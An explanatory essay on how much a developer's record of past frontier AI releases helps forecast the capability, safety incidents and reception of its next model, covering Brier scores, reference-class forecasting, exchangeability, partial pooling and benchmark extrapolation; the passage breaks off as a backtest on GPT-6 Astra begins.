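# How far a developer's past model releases reduce uncertainty about its next ones

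## What a release record is and how to tell whether it helps

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, usually a large language model that answers questions, writes code and operates software. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before each release, people want to know how capable the new model will be, whether something will go wrong with it and how the public will react. The company's earlier models are the natural place to look. How much they reveal about the next one is a forecasting question, and meteorologists and statisticians developed most of the tools for answering it long before frontier models existed.

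### What counts as a release

A release is a model, or a major update of one, that a developer makes available to users outside the company. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses nearly the same definition (plain text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It says a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so sending a model to outside testers is not yet a release. Internal use is not a release either, though a model can cause harm at that stage. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that developers increasingly run highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

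A release date can be hard to determine. Tom's Hardware, in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), reported that Google opened the model to cyber defenders first, with wider access to follow. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI kept another model, GPT-6 Cyber, for approved security customers, so most people will never use it. Releases are also hard to count. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models from four developers between 9 and 18 November 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that these two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the count could also be seven. Anyone who claims that something happens after one launch in five has to settle such cases first.

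### What becomes public, and when

The developer usually publishes a system card with the model, a report on its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers, among other things, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, responses to harmful requests, and the model's conduct as an agent carrying out tasks with software tools. SB 53 has made part of this reporting compulsory. When a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card, and they may black out trade secrets and security details.

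Successive model cards do not always cover the same information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found technical categories of information in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Some models do not get their own card. OpenAI documented GPT-5.2 in an addendum, *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, and described its safety approach as largely unchanged.

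Even within one company, scores copied from successive system cards do not form a time series on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores are generally not directly comparable with those in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI also built some of the safety tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates on those tests are not rates in ordinary use. Nineteen days after the launch, it corrected a set of health-benchmark figures that a misconfigured test had distorted.

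After the launch, outsiders add to what is known. Independent testers rank the model within days, and PYMNTS describes Artificial Analysis's ranking as a scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. Readers like thezvi go through the model's card to find what has changed since the last one. Incidents become public more slowly, and some never do. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, to a state office within 15 days of discovering it. But AGORA's copy of the law shows that these reports are exempt from the public records law, and from 2027 the office will produce only an anonymised, aggregated yearly summary. That summary may give the number of critical incidents the office reviewed without identifying the models involved.

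All of this together, the scores, failures, incidents and public response of a developer's earlier releases, makes up its release record.

### Three things to forecast

Capability is the easiest of the three to check. It is measured by a score on one test or on an index that combines many. The developer has the score before launch, the public usually gets it on launch day, and outside testers can confirm or dispute it soon after. The main complication is that the developer chooses which test results to publish.

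Safety incidents take two forms, rates and single events, which need different treatment. Measuring a rate, such as the share of conversations in which a model deceives its user, takes at least days or weeks of use and a large sample of real traffic, which usually only the developer has. A rollback, in which the developer withdraws a new model or update and restores the old one, is a single event. It can happen at any time after release, so a forecast of "no rollback" needs a time limit, such as "within 90 days".

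Reception is how users, buyers, the press and markets respond in the weeks after a release. It is known fairly quickly but has no single measure. Sales, user votes, press coverage and share prices can conflict, so a forecaster who hasn't chosen a measure beforehand can pick one that supports her forecast.

### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster gives each launch a probability of ending in a rollback. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecasting method calibrated if events that it gives probability *p* occur with relative frequency *p*. If she is calibrated, about one in five of the launches she gave 20% should end in a rollback. A single launch cannot show whether she is calibrated, because either outcome is consistent with a 20% forecast.

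Sharpness is how narrow or decisive a forecast is. A sharp forecast gives a probability close to 0 or 100% for a yes-or-no event, or a short interval for a test score. Unlike calibration, sharpness can be judged from the forecasts alone, without the outcomes, as Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) explain in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. A forecast of 0% or 100% for heads on a coin toss is perfectly sharp but useless. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

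The usual way to put both into one number comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For *n* yes-or-no events, the Brier score in its modern form is

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score of someone who is certain and wrong every time. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own figures run from 0 to 2.) He wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they think, and this one has that property. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and states *p*, the score she should expect is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q.

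The following case is invented. A developer makes ten launches, and two of them end in a rollback. Three people had forecast each launch:

| Stated probability of a rollback | Sum of squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 20% every time | 2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2² = 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 60% for the two, 10% for the other eight | 2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.1² = 0.4 | 0.04 |

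Skill is a forecast's improvement over a baseline, a simpler forecast used for comparison. It equals 1 − B/B₀, where B is the forecast's score and B₀ is the baseline's. The second forecaster has 36% skill over the first (1 − 0.16/0.25), and the third has 75% skill over the second (1 − 0.04/0.16).

### How often, and which one

Unlike the first forecaster, the second knows how often rollbacks happen. But she gives all ten launches the same forecast, so nobody could use her forecasts to decide which launch to delay. The third forecaster has some idea which launches are more likely to be rolled back.

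The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists with a public guide to checking forecasts, describes Allan Murphy's 1973 result that the Brier score splits into three terms. The first is calibration error, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the frequencies that follow them. The second is resolution, which is subtracted and measures how far the forecaster has sorted the cases into groups with different outcomes. The third is the uncertainty of the events themselves, which does not depend on the forecaster. For an event with frequency *f* it is f(1 − f), which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 here.

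For the first forecaster the sum is 0.09 − 0 + 0.16, and for the second it is 0 − 0 + 0.16. Learning the frequency removed only the calibration error, and no one who gives every launch the same probability can score below 0.16. The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything specific about the next launch. The third forecaster's sum is 0.04 − 0.16 + 0.16. She is less well calibrated than the second, because both of her 60% launches ended in a rollback and none of her 10% launches did, so her probabilities should have been closer to 100% and 0%. Her score is still better, at a quarter of the second forecaster's.

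The same holds for a quantity like a test score. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds, each with a centre drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an outcome drawn around that centre, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees the centre each time. A "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run spread of outcomes, so it issues the same forecast every round, with variance 2. Both pass the standard check for calibration, but the climatological forecaster's 90% interval is about 4.7 units wide, compared with 3.3 for the ideal forecaster. With AI models, the centre would be whatever is particular to the new model.

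A forecaster can use a record to judge which release is more likely to be rolled back if, for example, past rollbacks mostly followed large updates and the next update is large. But the forecaster then has to divide ten launches into smaller groups and decide which of them are comparable, which is itself difficult.

In the invented case, nobody knows the 20% until the tenth launch is over. Brier made the same point with rain on 3 occasions out of 10. The best constant forecast was 30%, but a forecaster would have had to estimate it from older weather records, and an estimate of 20% would have scored 0.22 instead of 0.21 on the modern scale. Small errors in the frequency generally worsen the score only slightly. For the ten launches, an estimate of 30% would have scored 0.17. A forecaster who had seen ten earlier launches without a single rollback, and so said 0%, would have scored 0.20. If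 every launch carries an independent 20% chance of a rollback, ten in a row will pass without one about 11% of the time.

These problems are worse for rare events. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that skill scores are unstable on small sets of data, and that rarer events require more cases. Raw scores can also look good without any forecasting skill. If an event follows one launch in a hundred, a person who always forecasts 0% gets a squared-error score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect, without identifying any of the launches it follows. The score also doesn't account for the consequences of different errors. The group notes that it can be right to deliberately overforecast an event when missing it would have serious consequences, but a squared-error score penalizes this heavily.

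The 36% also depends on the probability an uninformed forecaster is assumed to start with. Few people who follow the field would start from an even chance of a rollback. Compared with a starting estimate of 30%, a forecast based on the true frequency has a skill of only about 6%.

### Two baselines and the question

A useful baseline must be something that a forecaster can write down before the launch. Two of them will serve here, both deliberately naive.

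The previous-rate baseline is the forecast that the next model will show a behaviour as often as the last one did. If the last model deceived users in 8 of every 100,000 conversations (an invented figure), the forecast for the next model is also 8 in 100,000. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, apply this baseline at OpenAI to one category of misbehaviour at a time. Weather forecasters use the same idea, which they call persistence, when they predict that tomorrow will be like today.

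The trend baseline is the forecast that a score will keep rising at its past rate per unit of time. In another invented example, if the best score rose from 40 to 50 over a year, the forecast for a model released six months later is 55. This baseline is a better test for a score that has been climbing for years, because a forecast of no change would be too easy to beat.

Neither baseline needs any information about the new model beyond its release date. If someone tests the new model at length and still forecasts no better than the baselines, the tests have not improved the forecast, though they may be useful for other purposes.

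Two things matter about any release record: how much it improves forecasts of capability, incidents and reception over those of a person who has never seen it, and how much improvement is left to come from evidence about the new model itself. In the invented case, the first is the fall from 0.25 to 0.16 and the second is the fall from 0.16 to 0.04. The first fall overstates the record's value, because it assumes a frequency that no one knew in time.

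## Which past releases count as comparable

Before counting anything, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases she will treat as comparable. The invented developer had two rollbacks in ten launches, which suggests a 20% chance of a rollback for its eleventh. But the eleventh launch also belongs to other groups, such as launches by all developers, or launches of models that can work unattended for days, and rollbacks may be much more common in one group than in another.

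### The outside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes singular information, which is about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, while the usual sales of novels are distributional. People tend to neglect distributional information even when they have it. A builder who plans to finish on time is assuming no late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather. Each is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. Kahneman and Tversky recommended an "external approach", now usually called the outside view, which starts from how long such projects usually take.

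Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams he had known. He said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he thought the present team was slightly below average. The team finished eight years later. The expert already knew how the other teams had done when he made his first estimate, but he hadn't used that knowledge.

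A forecaster who takes the outside view can still use what she knows about the case. In Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, an expert first chooses a reference class and works out its distribution of outcomes. She then makes an intuitive estimate for the case and judges how well such estimates usually predict. The worse they predict, the further she moves hers towards the class average. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. He thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough estimate of the correlation between his predictions and actual sales. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If his impressions had no predictive value, he should forecast 4,000 for every book of this type. The same correction would apply to forecasts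 for an AI model that has impressed its first testers. Kahneman and Tversky presented the procedure as a suggestion and said that nobody had systematically evaluated it.

Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the idea into a procedure for large construction projects, which he calls reference class forecasting. It has three steps:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
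2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

In 2004, Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi sorted transport schemes into categories for the UK Department for Transport, using statistical tests to check that the risk of cost overruns was similar within each one. The roads category held 172 completed projects, and 80% of them had overrun by no more than 32%. A planner who will accept a 20% risk of overspending on a new road therefore adds 32% to the estimate, so £100 million becomes £132 million. For a railway, the planner adds 57%. Planners may use a smaller figure only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors did. A later version of the procedure, in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), also allows adjustments at the end.

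Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view is much more likely to produce a realistic estimate, because planners no longer have to imagine how the project will go. His paper came out two years after the British tables, too early to know whether projects would stay within budgets based on them. He also concedes that the method may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a class of comparable projects is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Most construction projects are new to the people planning them but use well-known technology. AI releases are closer to the reverse, since an experienced developer has launched many models but may never have launched one with the new model's abilities.

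### One release in five classes

The first step, choosing the class, is the hardest to justify. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls this a matter of "both art and science". Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class a forecaster chooses. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. One response is that probabilities are always relative to a class, so "20% among this developer's launches" and "40% among launches of unattended agents" can both be true of the same release. This removes the contradiction, but someone deciding whether to delay the launch still needs to know which number to act on.

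Suppose the developer's eleventh launch, from the earlier example, is the fifth model in its family and can run code unattended for days. The counts below are invented.

| Reference class | Past launches | Rollbacks | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier releases | 60 | 7 | 12% |
| Same developer | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Same model family | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Same training method, any developer | 12 | 3 | 25% |
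| Same affordances, any developer | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The model is the same in every row, and the forecast runs from 0% to 40%.

Counting all frontier releases as comparable gives the most cases, but it mixes minor updates with new flagships, and chatbots with agents that operate software. Releases from the same developer share staff, safety tests and a way of deciding when a model is ready. Models in one family are probably the most alike, though the developer decides which models share a family name, and a family may have only a few members. Models trained the same way could share faults, but outsiders often don't know how a developer trained its model. Releases can also be grouped by affordances, which are the things a model is able to do in its setting, such as browse the web, run code or work unattended for days. Affordances limit the harm a model can cause, so they seem especially relevant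 to incidents. They may matter less for reception, which could depend more on people's experience with the developer's earlier products. When an affordance is new, very few past releases share it.

Kahneman and Tversky describe the same trade-off for books. The widest class gives the best estimate of the distribution but may be too mixed for a meaningful comparison. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but the new book's sales could easily fall outside the range of the author's earlier ones. They suggest that books on the same topic might be the best compromise in this case, but they offer no rule for choosing a class in others.

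### When a count supports a forecast

Whichever class she chooses, the forecaster is assuming something about the cases in it. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out what. He called such cases "equivalent", but statisticians adopted Maurice Fréchet's word for them, "exchangeable". Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, trace the idea to de Finetti's years at the central statistics institute in Rome, between 1927 and 1931. Cases are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so that any could stand in for any other. Write Xᵢ = 1 if launch *i* ends in a rollback and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation of Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem*, the launches are exchangeable if

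P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X_π(1), X_π(2), …, X_π(n))

for every reordering π. If one of four launches is going to fail, the forecaster must think beforehand that it is as likely to be the first as the last. A person who expects the developer to learn from its mistakes doesn't think that, and neither does a person who expects more powerful models to fail more often.

De Finetti proved that exchangeable beliefs about a sequence with no fixed end have a simple form. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes them as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. The forecaster can reason as if each launch were a toss of the same biased coin whose bias θ she doesn't know. Her probability for any particular sequence with *k* rollbacks in *n* launches is

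∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dQ(θ)

where Q describes her uncertainty about θ. Only *k* and *n* appear in the formula, so the count contains everything she needs from the record. The reverse also holds for any stationary process, meaning one whose probabilities do not shift over time. According to *Exchangeable Processes*, such a process is exchangeable if and only if forecasts of it depend only on how often events have happened so far. A forecaster who uses only the count has therefore committed herself to exchangeability, even if she has never heard of it.

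If she starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely, the formula gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for a rollback at the next launch, after k rollbacks in n launches. The developer has had two rollbacks in ten launches, which gives 25%. The model family has had none in four, which gives 17%. That is more sensible than 0%, because even if the true rate were 20%, four launches in a row would pass without a rollback 41% of the time.

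Suppose the developer's two rollbacks came at its two most recent launches. The formula still gives a forecast of 25%. It is reasonable to ask what changed, but a forecaster who raises her forecast because the rollbacks were recent is no longer treating the launches as exchangeable. She needs a model of the change, and two events are very little evidence for one.

If later models usually do better, the scores of successive models are not exchangeable, but the gains from each model to the next might be. Kahneman and Tversky recommend this kind of reformulation. For example, it is easier to compare the percentages by which two very different products went over budget than to compare their development costs.

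### What a longer record buys

Suppose that a developer's gains on some test are independent draws from one normal distribution, whose mean and spread nobody knows. The forecaster has *n* past gains, with mean x̄ and sample standard deviation *s*. The interval that should contain the next gain 95% of the time is

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 under the square root accounts for the scatter of the next gain around the true mean, and the 1/n accounts for the error in estimating that mean from *n* cases. The factor *t* comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because *s* is also an estimate, and a few gains can happen to fall much closer together than gains generally do.

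| Past gains | t | √(1 + 1/n) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 1.155 | x̄ ± 4.97s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.095 | x̄ ± 3.04s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.049 | x̄ ± 2.37s |
| 20 | 2.09 | 1.025 | x̄ ± 2.14s |
| No limit | 1.96 | 1 | x̄ ± 1.96s |

The first few cases narrow the interval a great deal. For the same *s*, going from three gains to five narrows it by 39%, while going from ten to twenty narrows it by only about 10%. Even with unlimited past gains, the interval would still extend 1.96 standard deviations on each side, because releases differ from one another.

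A larger class of past releases may help little if its cases are more varied. Suppose the developer's last five gains average 6 points with a standard deviation of 3. The interval for the next gain is then 6 ± 9.1, or about −3 to 15. If twenty gains from the whole industry average 4 points with a standard deviation of 4, the interval is 4 ± 8.6, or about −5 to 13. The second interval is barely narrower, although it uses four times as many cases. Neither interval rules out a model that scores worse than the one before it.

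To narrow the interval below the floor set by comparable releases, the forecaster needs information about the new model itself, which Kahneman and Tversky call singular information. Under standard assumptions, they show that if predictions from this information have a correlation of ρ with the outcomes, the interval for the individual case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the interval for the class. A correlation of 0.4 makes the interval only 8% narrower, and halving it takes a correlation of about 0.87. Still, early test results with a correlation of 0.4 to the final score narrow the interval almost as much as doubling a record from ten gains to twenty, and a developer can run tests much sooner than it can launch ten more models.

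The table makes real releases look more predictable than they are. A lucky high score on one model inflates the gain before it and shrinks the gain after it, so successive gains are not independent. Some releases are minor updates, and others come after a year's work. If a developer occasionally makes a breakthrough, the distribution isn't normal, and large surprises will be more frequent than the formula implies. People also allow too little for such surprises. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure of, the truth typically falls outside those ranges more than 25% of the time.

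### Borrowing from other developers

A forecaster can combine a developer's own short record with the industry's longer one through partial pooling, which gives more weight to the developer's record as it grows. Safety engineers have used a version of this for systems in nuclear power plants, and *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The model is called two-stage because each system's failure rate is unknown, and so is the shape of the single distribution from which the rates are assumed to be independently drawn. Failure data from earlier systems narrow down that shape, and so indicate how good the common development process is. The new system's rate is another draw from the same distribution.

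For rollbacks, let each developer have its own rate, and let the average rate across developers be *m*. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the forecast for a developer with *k* rollbacks in *n* launches is

(k + w × m)/(n + w)

The forecast treats the developer as if it had made *w* extra launches with an average share of rollbacks, and *w* is larger when developers are more alike. In the invented record, the other developers had five rollbacks in 50 launches, so we take *m*, the average share, to be 10%. The developer itself had two rollbacks in 10 launches, or 20%. With *w* = 20 the forecast is 4/30, or 13%. With *w* = 5 it is 17%, and with *w* = 100 it is 11%. A new developer with no launches would get 10%. The full two-stage model assigns probabilities to the possible values of *m* and *w* instead of fixing them, updates those probabilities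 on the data, and averages the forecast over them.

One of the two main drawbacks Littlewood and colleagues name is that the assessor has to state a prior probability for every possible shape of the distribution. This is hard for a single system and harder for several, because she must also describe how their reliabilities are related. It would be a serious problem for AI. Ten launches from each of five or six developers provide little information about how much developers differ, so *w* would come mostly from the assessor's opinion.

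The other drawback is that experience with the earlier systems must apply fully to the new one. It does when nominally identical systems run in identical environments, but this is often hard to show for software. Partial pooling therefore still depends on the choice of reference class. It lets rollback rates differ between developers, but it treats the developers as exchangeable, and each developer's launches as exchangeable too. Littlewood and colleagues instead consider a narrower case, in which a new system replaces an old one that did the same job in the same environment, and the assessor states only how confident she is that the new one is no worse.

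### Choosing the class to suit the conclusion

A developer that wants to launch can correctly point out that no model in this family has needed a rollback, and a critic can correctly reply that two of the five models with the same affordances did. Planners who want their project approved can bias a forecast in this way if they choose which past outcomes to count. In that case, Flyvbjerg goes too far when he says that the outside view bypasses human bias, including deliberate misrepresentation, because it goes directly to outcomes.

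Flyvbjerg's own work suggests solving this by having someone else fix the classes in advance. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The government's table already put trams in the rail class, so an 80% chance of staying within budget meant adding 57%, for a total of £400 million. Arup found little justification for a smaller figure. The promoter could still argue that its project was special, but it had to argue against a figure it hadn't chosen.

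It would be harder to draw up such a table for AI releases. We have nothing like 172 finished cases to test whether a class is uniform, and categories go out of date quickly. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) sorted AI products listed on the website Product Hunt by technology. Autonomous agents made up 1% of the products added from May 2023 to October 2024, and 18% of those added from November 2024 to June 2026. A list of classes from early 2024 might not have included them as a separate class. Fixing the list shortly before each launch, before anyone has seen the new model's test results, would avoid some of this problem while still preventing people from choosing classes to suit those results.

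Another reply is to average over the classes. The five frequencies in the invented example average 19%. Averaging has an advantage because the squared error of an average forecast can never exceed the average squared error of the individual forecasts. If the launch passes without a rollback, the average forecast has a squared error of 0.037, while the five separate forecasts have an average squared error of 0.055. But the classes overlap, so some launches count several times, and anyone who can add classes to the list can still change the result. The average also hides how widely the forecasts vary, which in this example is from 0% to 40%.

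The most demanding way to choose between classes of past releases is to test how well each would have predicted earlier launches. For each launch, the forecaster makes a forecast from each class using only what had happened by then, and then compares the classes' Brier scores. Tang and colleagues did something related for AI incidents. They trained a model to rank past incidents by their relevance to a new product, with separate weights for shared features. A shared type of technology had the largest weight (1.18), followed by a shared field of use (1.06), while a shared model architecture had a weight of only 0.63. For 128 of 150 later products, a judge preferred the top-ranked incident to one chosen by text similarity.

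This is some reason to look beyond a model's own family when forecasting incidents. But the judge was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that had also supplied the relevance ratings for training, though a human rater agreed with it on 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons. The test also measured only whether an incident looked relevant to a product. A class of past releases would have to be tested on whether anything similar later happened to the product.

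Short records limit what that test can show. Suppose one class always gives a forecast of 10% and another always gives 30%, and both are scored on ten launches. If one launch ended in a rollback, the 10% class has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.13. If three did, the 30% class has the better score, 0.21 against 0.25. With two rollbacks they tie at 0.17. One rollback more or fewer decides which class looks better, so ten launches can identify a very bad class but can't show which of two reasonable ones is better. Publishing the forecast from each is then more honest than picking one.

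## Forecasting the next model's capability from earlier models

Capability scores have to be forecast differently from rollbacks because later models usually score higher. A forecaster has to predict the change from one model to the next. Developers have now released enough models to check how accurate such predictions have been.

### Extending one benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the share of them it completes. The simplest forecast, the trend baseline, plots the best scores against release dates and extends the line. But a score cannot pass 100%, so a straight line eventually gives impossible forecasts. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve instead. They rise slowly while nearly every task is too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest tasks are left. The usual formula is

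score = σ(a × date + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *a* sets how steep the curve is and *b* sets when it rises. Suppose the best score on an invented benchmark was 50% a year ago and is 73% now. A straight line through those two scores gives 96% in another year. On the S-curve through the same scores, the value inside the brackets has gone from 0 to 1, so next year it will be 2, and the forecast is 88%.

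The forecaster also has to decide which models to include. To predict what the best available model will do, she should fit the curve only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored. That leaves few points, and the usable record on any one benchmark is short because a new benchmark has little history and the best models soon all score close to the maximum on an old one.

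### Going through a general score

One way around this is to forecast in two steps. The forecaster first extrapolates a general measure of capability, which has a longer history than any single benchmark, and then converts the result into a benchmark score. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared this with the direct method. Their two steps are

general score = c × date + d

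benchmark score = σ(e × general score + f)

They fitted the first equation to frontier models only. They fitted the second to every model they had, because they expected a given general score to mean the same thing for a weak model as for a strong one.

One forecasting study tried two general scores of model capability. The first, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the largest share of the differences between models. It stops being useful once models reach the top of all the benchmarks in it. The second is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings have no ceiling, but they only measure a model relative to the others in the pool.

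To compare the methods, they ran a backtest, which means making forecasts for past dates using only the data from before those dates. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted the equations to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted them to the first two groups and forecast the third, and so on, for six benchmarks. They also tried training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, in place of the release date. The typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

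| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

When a forecast starts from the release date, using a general score reduces the error by a quarter to a third. When it starts from compute, using PC-1 reduces the error, but using Elo makes it much larger. Forecasts from the release date did well, which is convenient because most developers no longer publish how much compute they use. Pimpale and colleagues suspect that the date reflects both growing compute and better algorithms. The test compares the six methods only with each other, so it doesn't show how much any of them improves on a forecast of no change. Few models were on the frontier, and some of the test periods lasted only about two months.

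### What happened to the forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three benchmarks for agents. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems, on which a score of 1 matches a human expert's reference solution.

For the first two benchmarks they made two forecasts each, because a score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort people put into getting the best performance out of a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple set of tools and 62% with the best public set-up. That 29-point gap is more than three times the typical error of the best method in the backtest.

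"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that in January 2026 agents would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with the best elicitation. For Cybench, it predicted 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, it gave only a low-elicitation forecast, a score of 0.73.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, about 6 points below the forecast of 87%. The best score on Cybench was 82%, 16 points above the high-elicitation forecast of 66%. These errors are roughly what we would expect from the backtest. The 54% and 55% forecasts were for a plain set-up, so they can't be checked against the best public scores.

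Pimpale and colleagues expected the best RE-Bench score to reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The best score was 1.13, and it came a year before their central estimate. This was within the interval, but the interval spans nearly eight years, so the result is weak evidence for the method. The forecast also assumed little elicitation, and the final score covered only five of the seven tasks, so the two are not fully comparable.

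The paper warned that its forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for new models that spend more computation on reasoning before they answer. The forecast for Cybench was too low, but the one for SWE-bench Verified was not. Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified may be part of the explanation. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the benchmark. It found that at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI had thought faulty questions were an unlikely explanation, based on earlier estimates of a 5 to 10% error rate. Some models may still pass faulty tests, since OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, but a forecaster who extends a curve towards 100% is assuming that a perfect score is attainable.

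### One scale for many benchmarks

Elo ratings measure what people prefer in a conversation, which is an odd basis for forecasting hacking or software repair. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a general score from benchmark results instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single capability score per model, uses the same method with different units. The score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

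score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 2, a model half a unit above that level scores 73%. Ho and colleagues estimated all these quantities together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests.

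The predicted scores depend only on differences between capabilities and difficulties, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

The formula contains no dates, yet the best models' capabilities rose in a nearly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That interval covers only the average slope, so an interval for the next model's capability has to be wider.

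Ho and colleagues extended the line three years, to October 2028, and got a capability of about 4.4. To make this easier to interpret, they converted it into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They got 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Because the time horizon grows exponentially with capability, a modest uncertainty in capability becomes a more than tenfold range in task length.

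The general score is also a better guide to the time horizon than most individual benchmarks. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. The median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%, and scores on SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons worse than guessing the same value for every model would have. Forecasters of general capability should therefore not rely on one well-known benchmark, even one that tests practical work.

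### A backtest on the Epoch Capabilities Index

These trends can be tested on a recent flagship, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released on 3 September 2026. It scored 167 on the ECI, up from 162 for OpenAI's best earlier model, released in April 2026. Using data up to two days before the launch, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The forecasts below are simple calculations from figures like these, and nobody published them before the launch.

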